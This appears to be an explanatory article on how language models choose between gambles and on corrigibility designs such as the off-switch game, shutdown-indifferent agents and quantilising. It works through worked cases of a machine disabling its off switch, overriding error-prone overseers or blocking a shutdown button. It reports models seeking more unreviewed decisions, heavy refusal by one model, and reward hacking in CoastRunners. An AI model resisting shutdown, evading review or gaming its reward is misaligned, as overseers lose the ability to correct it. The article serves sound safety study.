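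## How language models choose between gambles

When a gamble states its odds, an observer has less need to guess what probabilities an AI system has in mind. Researchers have therefore given language models the kinds of gamble that economists give people, to test whether the models depart from expected-utility theory in the same ways. Older models often seemed to, but most newer ones pick the option with the higher expected value, which is a special case of maximising expected utility.

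### Ahead or behind with two minutes left

Prospect theory predicts that people take more risk when they are losing than when they are winning. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, show the same pattern. Each scenario offered three options with the same expected value: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two. Each scenario had two versions, one about making gains and one about preventing losses.

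| Scenario | Chose the safe option (gains) | Chose the safe option (losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The first three scenarios fit prospect theory, the next two show little effect, and the career scenario reverses it.

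The championship result is the most striking, but it is weak evidence for prospect theory. In the gains version the game is tied, and in the losses version the team is 15 points behind. A coach who cares only about winning should take a certain lead when the game is tied, and gains nothing by protecting half a point when 15 behind. The options therefore differ in expected utility even though their expected points are equal. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this problem in 1979 by making the final sums of money identical in both versions. The border dispute has a milder form of the problem, since a state that gives way to an incursion may invite another, a point that appears in one of o3's answers.

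Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the choices in mathematical symbols, without a story. Both models answered every time that the options were equally good. He concluded that the bias comes from the language of the scenario, which is plausible. But because the expected values were always equal, the experiment measured only how models break ties, not whether a story would lead them to choose an option with lower expected value. In the military scenarios, o3 worked out the expected values about 85% of the time, found no difference, and had to choose on some other basis.

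### Reasoning before answering

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several families on the four axioms of expected utility. Models that reasoned in writing before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately.

The researchers then studied one small reasoning model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, in more detail. Its choices switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher. The researchers fitted the formulas of prospect theory to these choices and found that the model used probabilities almost exactly as stated and valued each extra dollar about as much as the last. It also showed little of people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

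Unknown probabilities were an exception. Given a choice between a known 50% chance of winning and a bet on one colour from a two-colour mixture in unknown proportions, the model strongly preferred the known chance, as people do with Ellsberg's urns. This preference violates expected-utility theory only if the model also avoids the unknown mixture when betting on the other colour.

The model maximises expected value by default, but a sentence or two in the prompt can change that. When Tak and colleagues prompted it to act afraid, it rejected essentially every gamble, however favourable. When they instead altered its internal activity in a direction associated with fear, it gambled less but still responded to the size of the payoff.

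### Portfolios and one-letter answers

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models, from Meta's Llama 3.1 to Claude 4.6 Sonnet, without letting them reason before answering. Each model chose between two investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how far returns typically differ from the average.

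The researchers summarised each model's choices with the formula

V = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. If β is zero, the model cares only about expected return, and a higher β means more caution. The formula is the expected utility of someone whose utility for a return of x is x − βx², so caution of this kind is compatible with the theory.

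Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011, and differences of this size can change a decision. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 10% and 30%. With GPT-4o mini's β of 0.004, the first is worth 4.5 and the second 6. With GPT-4o's β of 0.007, the first is worth 4.1 and the second 3. So if a client didn't mention risk, GPT-4o mini would put their savings in the second portfolio and GPT-4o would put them in the first, even though both models come from the same company.

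All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk whenever one was available. Their rankings were also rarely circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Eleven models ranked at least 95.7% of the relevant sets of three portfolios without such a circle, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so for 85.7%.

The models did much worse on two other tests. In one, options A and B were the same portfolio, so a model should have been equally likely to choose either letter. GPT-4o's average score corresponds to odds of more than 200 to 1 in favour of one letter. This bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide a close choice. In the other test, the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the first two, which should have left the odds between those two unchanged. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives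 and is different from the independence axiom. The score of the worst model, Google's Gemma 4, corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. Adding the third portfolio changed the strength of the preference between the first two, but usually not which one was preferred.

Buchanan and Foster also changed a model's attitude to risk. They trained a small Llama model towards two values of β, one nearly risk-neutral and one cautious, and its later choices closely matched the targets.

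### Two prices for the St Petersburg game

People will pay only a few dollars to play the St Petersburg coin-tossing game, although its expected value is infinite. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay. The models dated from December 2024 to April 2026, and most ran with their reasoning mode off. At the more random of two settings, 26 of the 28 named a finite sum, and the median was $10.

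This resemblance to human caution disappeared when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses. The shortened game has an expected value of $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid that amount. At least 11 models must therefore have offered $10 or less for the full game and $21 for the shortened one. But the full game always pays at least as much as the shortened one, and sometimes far more, so no utility function that increases with money fits both bids.

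A likely explanation is that the models calculate when calculation gives a usable price and otherwise give a conventional answer. The game is famous, and text about it often describes people who would pay only a few dollars to play.

The researchers also told the models they had either $100 or $10,000. Thirteen of the 28 models offered nearly all of it. An expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility and $10,000 would pay about $14 for one play. Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt made some answers more human-like but left about two-thirds of the response patterns unchanged.

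### A gamble worth ten tokens

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers the most recent models. It measured their certainty equivalents for a range of gambles.

In the basic test, a model chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which has an expected value of 10. The tokens were game points with no stated value. The researchers varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 and asked each of these eleven questions 50 times. They fitted a smooth curve to the share of answers that took the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

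The value that OpenAI's full-size models placed on the gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1's figure is close to the value of about 7.5 tokens that prospect theory predicts for people, using the parameters Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. But this one figure isn't enough to show that GPT-4.1 followed prospect theory, because an expected-utility maximiser whose utility for x tokens is x^0.71 would also value the gamble at about 7.57.

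A score of 9.49 counts as neutral even though the gamble is worth 10, probably because of how models break ties. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine models a sure sum or an even gamble, for amounts of up to £12. When the two had the same expected value, most of the models usually took the sure sum. A neutral model that breaks ties this way takes the gamble over 9 sure tokens but takes 10 sure tokens over the gamble, so the fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between, at 9.5. A neutral model that broke ties in favour of the gamble would score 10.5.

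Marks and Vollberg also found independent signs of the trend towards expected value. Five of their nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% when it had the lower. In their choices, the nine models weighted a loss between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily as an equal gain, compared with 2.25 times in the 1992 version of prospect theory.

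OpenAI's smaller models moved toward risk neutrality less steadily. GPT-4.1 mini valued the ten-token gamble at 10.02 tokens and GPT-5.4 nano at only 7.06, but every size of GPT-5.6 was within half a token of neutral.

### Why the answers became stable

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes to the prompt affected the certainty equivalent. They wrote about 70 variants, some in the style of a legal contract or a detective novel, and others with an added remark such as "My poker group will see your answer." The table shows, in tokens, how much the certainty equivalent varied.

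| Model | Standard deviation when repeating the same prompt | Change when seeing the sure amounts together or separately |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 1.459 |

A higher number means a less stable model, so Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. At one point the researchers mistakenly describe it as substantially more stable than the others.

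Their hypothesis is that models became stable because they increasingly decide by calculating expected value. A calculation gives the same answer however someone words the question, whereas a judgement may not. Results from the older OpenAI models provide some support for this. Those models were closer to neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together and when they could reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

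The newer models differed in how they treated the story around a gamble, not simply in their ability to calculate. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had other language models read 13,538 answers in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and they rarely got it wrong. The older models often identified the option with the higher expected value but chose the other because of the story. Newer models tended to ignore the story. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model's written reasons may not be what caused its choice, but six of the seven newer models also chose the lower expected value less often than their predecessors.

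Models can also give stable answers by following a rule other than expected value. Some scenarios had a threshold; for example, a bridge would close if the outcome fell below a certain level. Models that refused to risk crossing the threshold departed from expected value, but their answers hardly changed when the wording did. Their answers varied much more in scenarios where a low outcome was undesirable but had no specific consequence. Stable answers seem to require a clear rule, and for most newer models that rule is expected value.

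### Caution at higher stakes

Models were almost perfectly neutral about risk when the stakes were tokens, but not when they were large sums of money. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times a given amount, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. They stated the expected value in the prompt, so the models didn't need to calculate it.

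| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

The discount is how far the certainty equivalent falls below the expected value. At the largest stake, GPT-5.6 would give up about $800,000 of expected winnings to avoid the gamble. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake.

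Expected-utility theory predicts that anyone with a concave utility function over wealth will grow more cautious as the stakes rise. Someone with logarithmic utility and $100,000 would discount the $10 gamble by almost nothing and the $10 million gamble by about 13%. GPT-5.6 follows roughly this pattern. The 5% discounts on the $10 gamble are harder to explain this way, because a person with logarithmic utility would apply a discount that large only if her total wealth were about $15.

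Some models also became more cautious when they chose for someone else. Claude Opus 5 valued the ten-token gamble at 9.10 when playing for itself and 7.98 when playing for a person. Moonshot's Kimi K3 valued it at 9.60 and 7.76, and GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.50 in both cases. The extra caution may be sensible, since most people dislike risk.

### Claude Opus 5 and the meaning of the numbers

The researchers then placed similar gambles in 13 realistic scenarios. Most of the newer models treated these much as they treated gambles stated only in numbers. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the scenarios because it considered duties and side effects that were not included in the numbers.

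In one scenario, language models choose between two sets of rules for an AI system. The first lets the system make a fixed share of its decisions without human review. The second gives an even chance of either 80 or 10 unreviewed decisions in every 100, for an expected value of 45. Claude Opus 5 chose the fixed share even when it was only 14 in every 100. It wrote that human oversight catches its errors and that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 turned down a fixed share of 34 in every 100, on the grounds that the gamble's expected value was higher.

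Opus 5's answer is consistent with expected-utility theory. A utility function doesn't have to increase with the number of unreviewed decisions, and one that decreased would favour the option with 14. The other two models treated that number as the utility and maximised it. Few people want an AI system to seek as much independence as possible, but someone who did would approve of their answers.

In another scenario, a manager of teachers' pensions must choose between a guaranteed annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious here too. In one answer, Gemini explained that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them, which is Bernoulli's argument for using utility instead of money. These models can apply the argument when a familiar setting prompts it, but in most other scenarios they did not.

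Judgement of this kind makes a model's answers less consistent. When the pension scenario offered a sure 5%, Claude Opus 5 took it in one answer and chose the gamble in another, giving detailed and plausible reasons both times. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In the scenario about unreviewed decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when the sure option came first.

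Mikaelson and colleagues describe the newer models as a step towards less subtlety and flexibility. This supports the worry that machines built on a formula will be rigid, but the formula here is expected value rather than expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser could respond to everything Opus 5 mentioned if its utility function covered reviewed decisions and unpaid pensions.

### How models can be both cautious and nearly neutral

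Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in every model they tested, while Mikaelson and colleagues found several models that were almost risk-neutral. The two studies tested mostly different models, but their results would be compatible even if they had tested the same ones. The table applies the portfolio formula to two investments, using rounded values of β. The first offers an even chance of a 20% return or no return, so its numbers match the token gamble. The second is the riskiest kind of portfolio in the study, with an expected return of 18% and a standard deviation of 55%.

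| Model | β | Certainty equivalent of the first investment | Certainty equivalent of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.003 | 9.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 9.2% | −5.3% |
| Ministral 3 | 0.011 | 8.6% | −16.0% |

A model with GPT-4o mini's β would look almost risk-neutral in the token test, but it would give up the second investment for a sure return of about a quarter of that investment's expected value. The same attitude to risk can therefore look nearly neutral or clearly risk-averse, depending on how widely the outcomes vary.

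The tasks also differed in other ways. The portfolio study asked for a financial decision, and even the newest models were cautious in finance. It also gave risk as a standard deviation instead of listing the possible outcomes, and required a one-letter answer. The token test gave both outcomes and their probabilities, and most of the newest models could reason before replying. Tak and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning alone moves choices towards expected value.

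Neither study shows how models treat small probabilities. Every gamble in the November study had even odds, but people depart from expected value most visibly when a large gain or loss is unlikely. A model that values a 50% chance of 20 tokens at exactly 10 tokens might still overpay for a lottery ticket or insurance.

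## AI designs with and without a fixed utility function

When some language models compared sets of rules for an AI system, they treated the number of unreviewed decisions as something to maximise, although few people would want that. An engineer who writes an objective for a machine can make the same mistake. If the objective leaves out something people care about, the machine will not take it into account, and a more capable machine will pursue the wrong objective more effectively. This is the clearest case for calling expected-utility maximisers rigid.

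### A boat that never finished the race

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a program that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, with the game's score as its reward. The program found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course.

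The program was flexible about its methods, since it found a tactic its designers had not intended. But it could not detect that the score had stopped measuring good racing, so more training would only have made it better at going in circles.

One remedy is to add the missing considerations to the objective. In the version Naudé gives, an agent chooses a gamble L to maximise the expected value of U(L) − C(L), where C(L) is the cost to everyone else. But someone then has to estimate that cost for every possible side effect, including unforeseen ones.

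Another approach is to let designers choose from a wider range of objectives. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. They note that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, regardless of the rewards it was given. In their version, utility can depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations instead of a stream of rewards, and the agent can leave some probabilities imprecise. A designer could give low utility to any history in which the boat wins points without racing, but would have to think of that possibility first.

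### A machine that is unsure what people want

Designers can also keep expected utility but make the machine uncertain which utility function it should maximise. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that aims to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

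Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −10. The person knows which value is correct and vetoes the action if it is −10.

| The machine's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

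The machine waits for the person's decision because it contains information about what she wants. For the same reason, Savage's shopper tasted the grapes before buying them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. If a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10 and switching off 0, even a machine that is 99% sure the action is good should wait, since acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

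A machine that treated the off switch as a random hazard, like lightning, would behave differently. If it thought there was a 30% chance that the person would switch it off, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so it would do better to disable the switch and act, which is worth 2. Omohundro's chess robot is in a similar position, because it can't learn anything about the value of winning at chess from being switched off.

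A machine can maximise expected utility while still learning what a person wants. Each veto changes its estimate of the person's preferences, so it has a reason to accept correction as long as it expects the correction to be right. This is a good reply to the objection that such a machine would be rigid.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

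0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is more than the 2 units from acting only if e is below 0.4. That is also the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts immediately. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the machine defers only to people it considers less likely to make a mistake than itself. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, it would ignore anyone who made mistakes more than 5% of the time.

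An AI should sometimes prevent a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident missile-warning system would also withhold the switch from an officer like Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm.

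People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a noisy-rational model, in which the probability that the person allows an action worth U to her is

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means a more error-prone person. The table applies this formula to the same action.

| β | Chance of a wrong decision | Value of waiting | The machine's best choice |
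|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% | 6.0 | Wait |
| 5 | 11.9% | 4.8 | Wait |
| 10 | 26.9% | 3.3 | Wait |
| 20 | 37.8% | 2.2 | Wait |
| 30 | 41.7% | 1.8 | Act |

A designer can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Suppose the evidence supports 95% confidence in the action, but the designer has fixed the machine's confidence at 60%. If the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the machine will wait, even though waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9 given the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding uncertainty reduced that value more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

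Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon tested the idea with machine-learning methods in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In each of 1,000 simulations, a machine learned a simulated person's utilities from 30 error-prone choices, then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. Of the four learning methods they compared, the one that kept only a best estimate of the utilities never deferred, while the three that tracked uncertainty sometimes did. This follows mathematically, because a machine that is certain what someone wants expects no benefit from deferring to her, only the risk that she will make a mistake.

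The simulated people's errors matched the machines' assumptions, but real people's errors may not. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's finding that a machine with mistaken assumptions about someone's rationality or values may still resist correction. In the example above, suppose the person makes mistakes 10% of the time but the machine assumes 50%. It will value waiting at 1 instead of the correct 5, and will act immediately.

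### What the person and the machine each know

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, someone wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

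| Her system | Result of running code for version 1.0 | Result of running code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, she should refuse if she is running version 1.0 and agree if she is running version 2.0. This is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person, even though the two have exactly the same goals.

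The assistant could tell her which code it has. She could then make the right decision every time, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make the best policy less deferential, and so can giving the person more information. Better-informed people therefore don't always make a machine more likely to accept being switched off.

Deference also depends on the machine having no better source of information than the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. A machine would also stop consulting people if doing so lost more value than it gained. In the original example, waiting is worth 4 more than acting, so the machine would stop asking if each question reduced the value of waiting by more than 4.

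*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that already aims to maximise a person's utility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts changes to that goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities is enough to make a machine accept correction in an adapted version of Garber's game. These proposals rely less on the machine correctly guessing what people want, but developers would still have to get a trained system to adopt the modified goal or the utilities.

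### Working out what people want from what they do

People's departures from expected-utility theory matter even for a machine that follows the theory perfectly, because a machine that serves people often has to learn their utilities from their choices. It could misread the home-insurance customers who paid $100 a year to avoid a small chance of losing $500. If it assumes that they maximise expected utility and know the odds, it will conclude that they are extremely afraid of risk, and may keep their savings in cash. If it assumes that they overestimated their chance of making a claim, it may invest the money in shares.

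The noisy-rational formula is a common way to allow for mistakes. For a choice between A and B, it becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))/β))

so a person usually picks the better option but sometimes slips, especially when the options are close. This works if the slips are random. But suppose a smoker who wants to quit accepts 95 of the 100 cigarettes she is offered. According to the formula, smoking has a higher utility for her than refusing, by β × ln(95/5), or about 2.9β. Her struggle to quit looks like five slips.

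Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difficulty is not specific to any one formula. They explain a person's behaviour using a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which describes how she turns wants into actions. The planner may be perfectly rational, biased or perverse. Any behaviour fits many combinations of the two, including absurd ones.

| What the smoker wants | How she chooses |
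|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the best option |
| To avoid everything she does | She always takes the worst option |
| Nothing at all | She acts the same way whatever she wants |
| To quit | She gives in to cravings |

All four accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer will not settle which is right. Most people would call only the last a sensible description. The first row makes any agent a utility maximiser by assigning utility 1 to whatever it did. That was harmless in a debate, but a machine that acted on it would help her buy cigarettes.

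When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The absurd accounts are among the simplest because they need little more than a list of what the person does, while a sensible account also has to describe her biases. For any sensible account, there is also another of about the same length that reverses both her wants and her planner. A general preference for simplicity is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, although the argument is partly informal because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

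People still manage to understand one another. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because we share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that designers must give machines similar assumptions. One might be that the smoker's statements when she is calm are better evidence of what she wants than her actions during a craving. Asking her does not avoid the need for assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour, and the machine has to assume she means it.

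### Prospect theory as a training objective

Some developers have built a model of human psychology into training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard method for training language models on people's choices between two answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer and uses a value function from prospect theory.

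For each answer, let r be the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give that answer now than before this training began. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model might give. Training then tries to raise the value

v = σ(b × (r − z)) for a good answer, and v = σ(b × (z − r)) for a bad one

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and b is usually about 0.1. A good answer at the reference point has a value of 0.50. At 10 units above it the value is 0.73, at 20 units 0.88 and at 30 units 0.95, so each further gain adds less, as in prospect theory.

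Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO performed as well as or better than DPO on models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows one model's scores on school mathematics problems and a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training method | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
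| KTO without a reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with a straight-line value function | 42.0% | 6.1% |

The reference point and the curve both help, but this is weak evidence that KTO works because it captures human psychology. By default, KTO gives gains and losses equal weight, whereas people weigh losses more heavily, and it leaves out probability weighting. Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer an explanation unrelated to attitudes to risk, which is that the curve is nearly flat at both ends, so KTO largely ignores answers that are very hard to learn from, many of which may have the wrong label.

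Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added the missing probability weighting in *Humanline*. Training on answers collected in advance is cheaper than training on fresh answers from the model, but usually gives worse results. In their instruction-following tests, models trained on fresh answers beat a leading model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained on collected answers did. The weighting closed this gap, provided the collected answers were good. It also let them collect answers up to 64 times less often when training on mathematics, without hurting performance. The mathematics result is a reason to doubt the psychological explanation, since an answer's correctness does not depend on how anyone perceives probabilities.

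KTO has spread to other uses, such as making reasoning models more factual in *MR-Align* (2025). KTO does not give the finished model human attitudes to gambles, because the value function describes how people judge answers, not how the model should choose. Developers can adjust a trained model's attitude to risk separately, without retraining it. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Google's Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles and found a pattern in its internal activity that matched its preferences. Strengthening the pattern made the model take more risks, and reversing it made the model more cautious.

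### Leaving some options unranked

Methods for learning people's utility functions assume that people have them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that if some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, no such function exists. The objection also applies to a machine that is uncertain which utility function a person has, because it is still designed on the assumption that she has one.

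Suppose someone rates flats for space and location. Flat A scores 8 for space and 2 for location, while flat B scores 3 and 6. If she weights the two equally, A wins by 5 to 4.5. If she gives space a weight of 0.4 and location 0.6, B wins by 4.8 to 4.4. She has no settled weights, so her answer changes from day to day when she is forced to choose. Benavoli and colleagues showed that a rational person like this can look error-prone, and a machine that models her as error-prone has less reason to defer to her.

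One proposal lets people say that they can't compare two options. The machine learns several utility functions and treats one option as better only if it scores higher on all of them. In the proposal's model, this restores the result that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. However, the machine will often have no recommendation, and several functions are harder to learn than one.

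Thornley wants to give the machine itself preferential gaps, so that it has no reason to resist being switched off. He proved that a machine that prefers its shutdown button pressed, or prefers it unpressed, will try to bring that about, and that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Both results rely on standard assumptions about preferences, including completeness, so he proposes dropping completeness. The machine would have preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times.

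Suppose a factory robot will make 10 parts if its owner switches it off at noon and 20 if she waits until evening, and the two are equally likely. The robot could block its off button, which would take as much effort as making one part and would raise the chance of running until evening to 90%.

| | Parts if it stops at noon | Parts if it stops in the evening | Expected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
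| Interfere with the button | 9 | 19 | 18 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of parts interferes with the shutdown button. Thornley's robot leaves the button alone because it only compares outcomes with the same shutdown time, and interfering would mean one fewer part whether shutdown comes at noon or in the evening.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. An agent received less reward for coins if it repeatedly chose the same shutdown time. The agents learned to collect coins effectively while varying when they shut down. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour in very simple agents, but not that the behaviour would survive in a capable system working on long tasks. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, two friends gain by giving up their vetoes over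 pizza toppings, which illustrates how training might instead fill gaps in an agent's preferences.

### Giving the off switch absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues suggest dropping the continuity axiom. A designer could give a machine extra utility for obeying a shutdown command, but any finite bonus may eventually be too small. If obeying is worth 100 and each finished task is worth 30, the machine will obey when three tasks remain (worth 90) but ignore the command when four remain (worth 120). An infinite bonus would prevent this, but then every option that includes it has infinite utility, so utility no longer ranks good tasks above bad ones.

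One design gives each option two utilities and compares them in order. The machine ranks options first by whether they obey the command, and uses the tasks only to break ties, so no number of tasks can outweigh a command to shut down.

Giving shutdown commands absolute priority is difficult under uncertainty. If almost any action has some tiny chance of making the machine miss a command, a machine that applies the rule to probabilities will spend all its effort on reducing that chance and never get to its other tasks. A person who would pay a penny to remove any risk of death, however small, has the same problem. Benavoli and colleagues recognise the problem for rules such as "do not kill", which might forbid driving a car. They think shutdown is more manageable because the command is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot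 switches off. This makes absolute priority more plausible for an off switch than for morality in general.

### Settling for a good enough action

Herbert Simon suggested that people often satisfice, or take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A machine could do the same, but a minimum standard does not rule out extreme actions. For example, a CoastRunners program that needed only 5,000 points could still get them by going in circles.

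Quantilising, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits such actions. The machine ranks a range of actions that people might take by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction. Suppose people go in circles in 1 of every 1,000 games of CoastRunners. If going in circles scores highest, a maximiser will do it every time, but a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth will do it at most 1% of the time, because that tenth contains 100 of every 1,000 games.

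This protection is limited by the range of human actions, and it weakens with repetition. If the program has a 1% chance of going in circles in each race, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 races. The program also gives up any tactic, good or bad, that people would almost never try.

A common way of training language models has a similar effect. Developers reward good answers but subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. As Ethayarajh and colleagues explain, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

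P(original model gives the answer) × exp(reward / c)

where c is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives an odd answer 1% of the time and its usual answer 99% of the time, and the odd answer's reward is 2 units higher. With c = 1, the trained model will give the odd answer about 7% of the time. With c = 0.25, it will do so about 97% of the time. A weak penalty therefore leaves something close to a maximiser, and a strong one keeps the original model's faults along with its good habits.

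### Roles and written principles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as tutor or general assistant, rather than aim to satisfy preferences at all. The people affected, they argue, should negotiate those norms. For example, an AI tutor that followed the norms of teaching would help a pupil learn, even if she would prefer it to do her homework for her.

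Designing AI to follow negotiated norms fits much of how people treat doctors and teachers, whom we expect to keep to professional standards even when a client would prefer otherwise. The case for this design is philosophical so far, and it leaves hard questions about who takes part in the negotiation and what a machine should do when norms conflict. A machine that must choose under uncertainty still has to compare the options its norms allow, perhaps by their expected utility.

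Developers already train models on standards written in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, then learns from the revisions. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers better fits the principles, and these judgements provide the reward for further training. A principle such as "be polite" can cover situations that nobody listed, including which slice of cake to leave for others, so it is less rigid than a utility function based only on the size of the slice. But the second stage still has an objective, since it trains the model to earn a high reward based on the principles.

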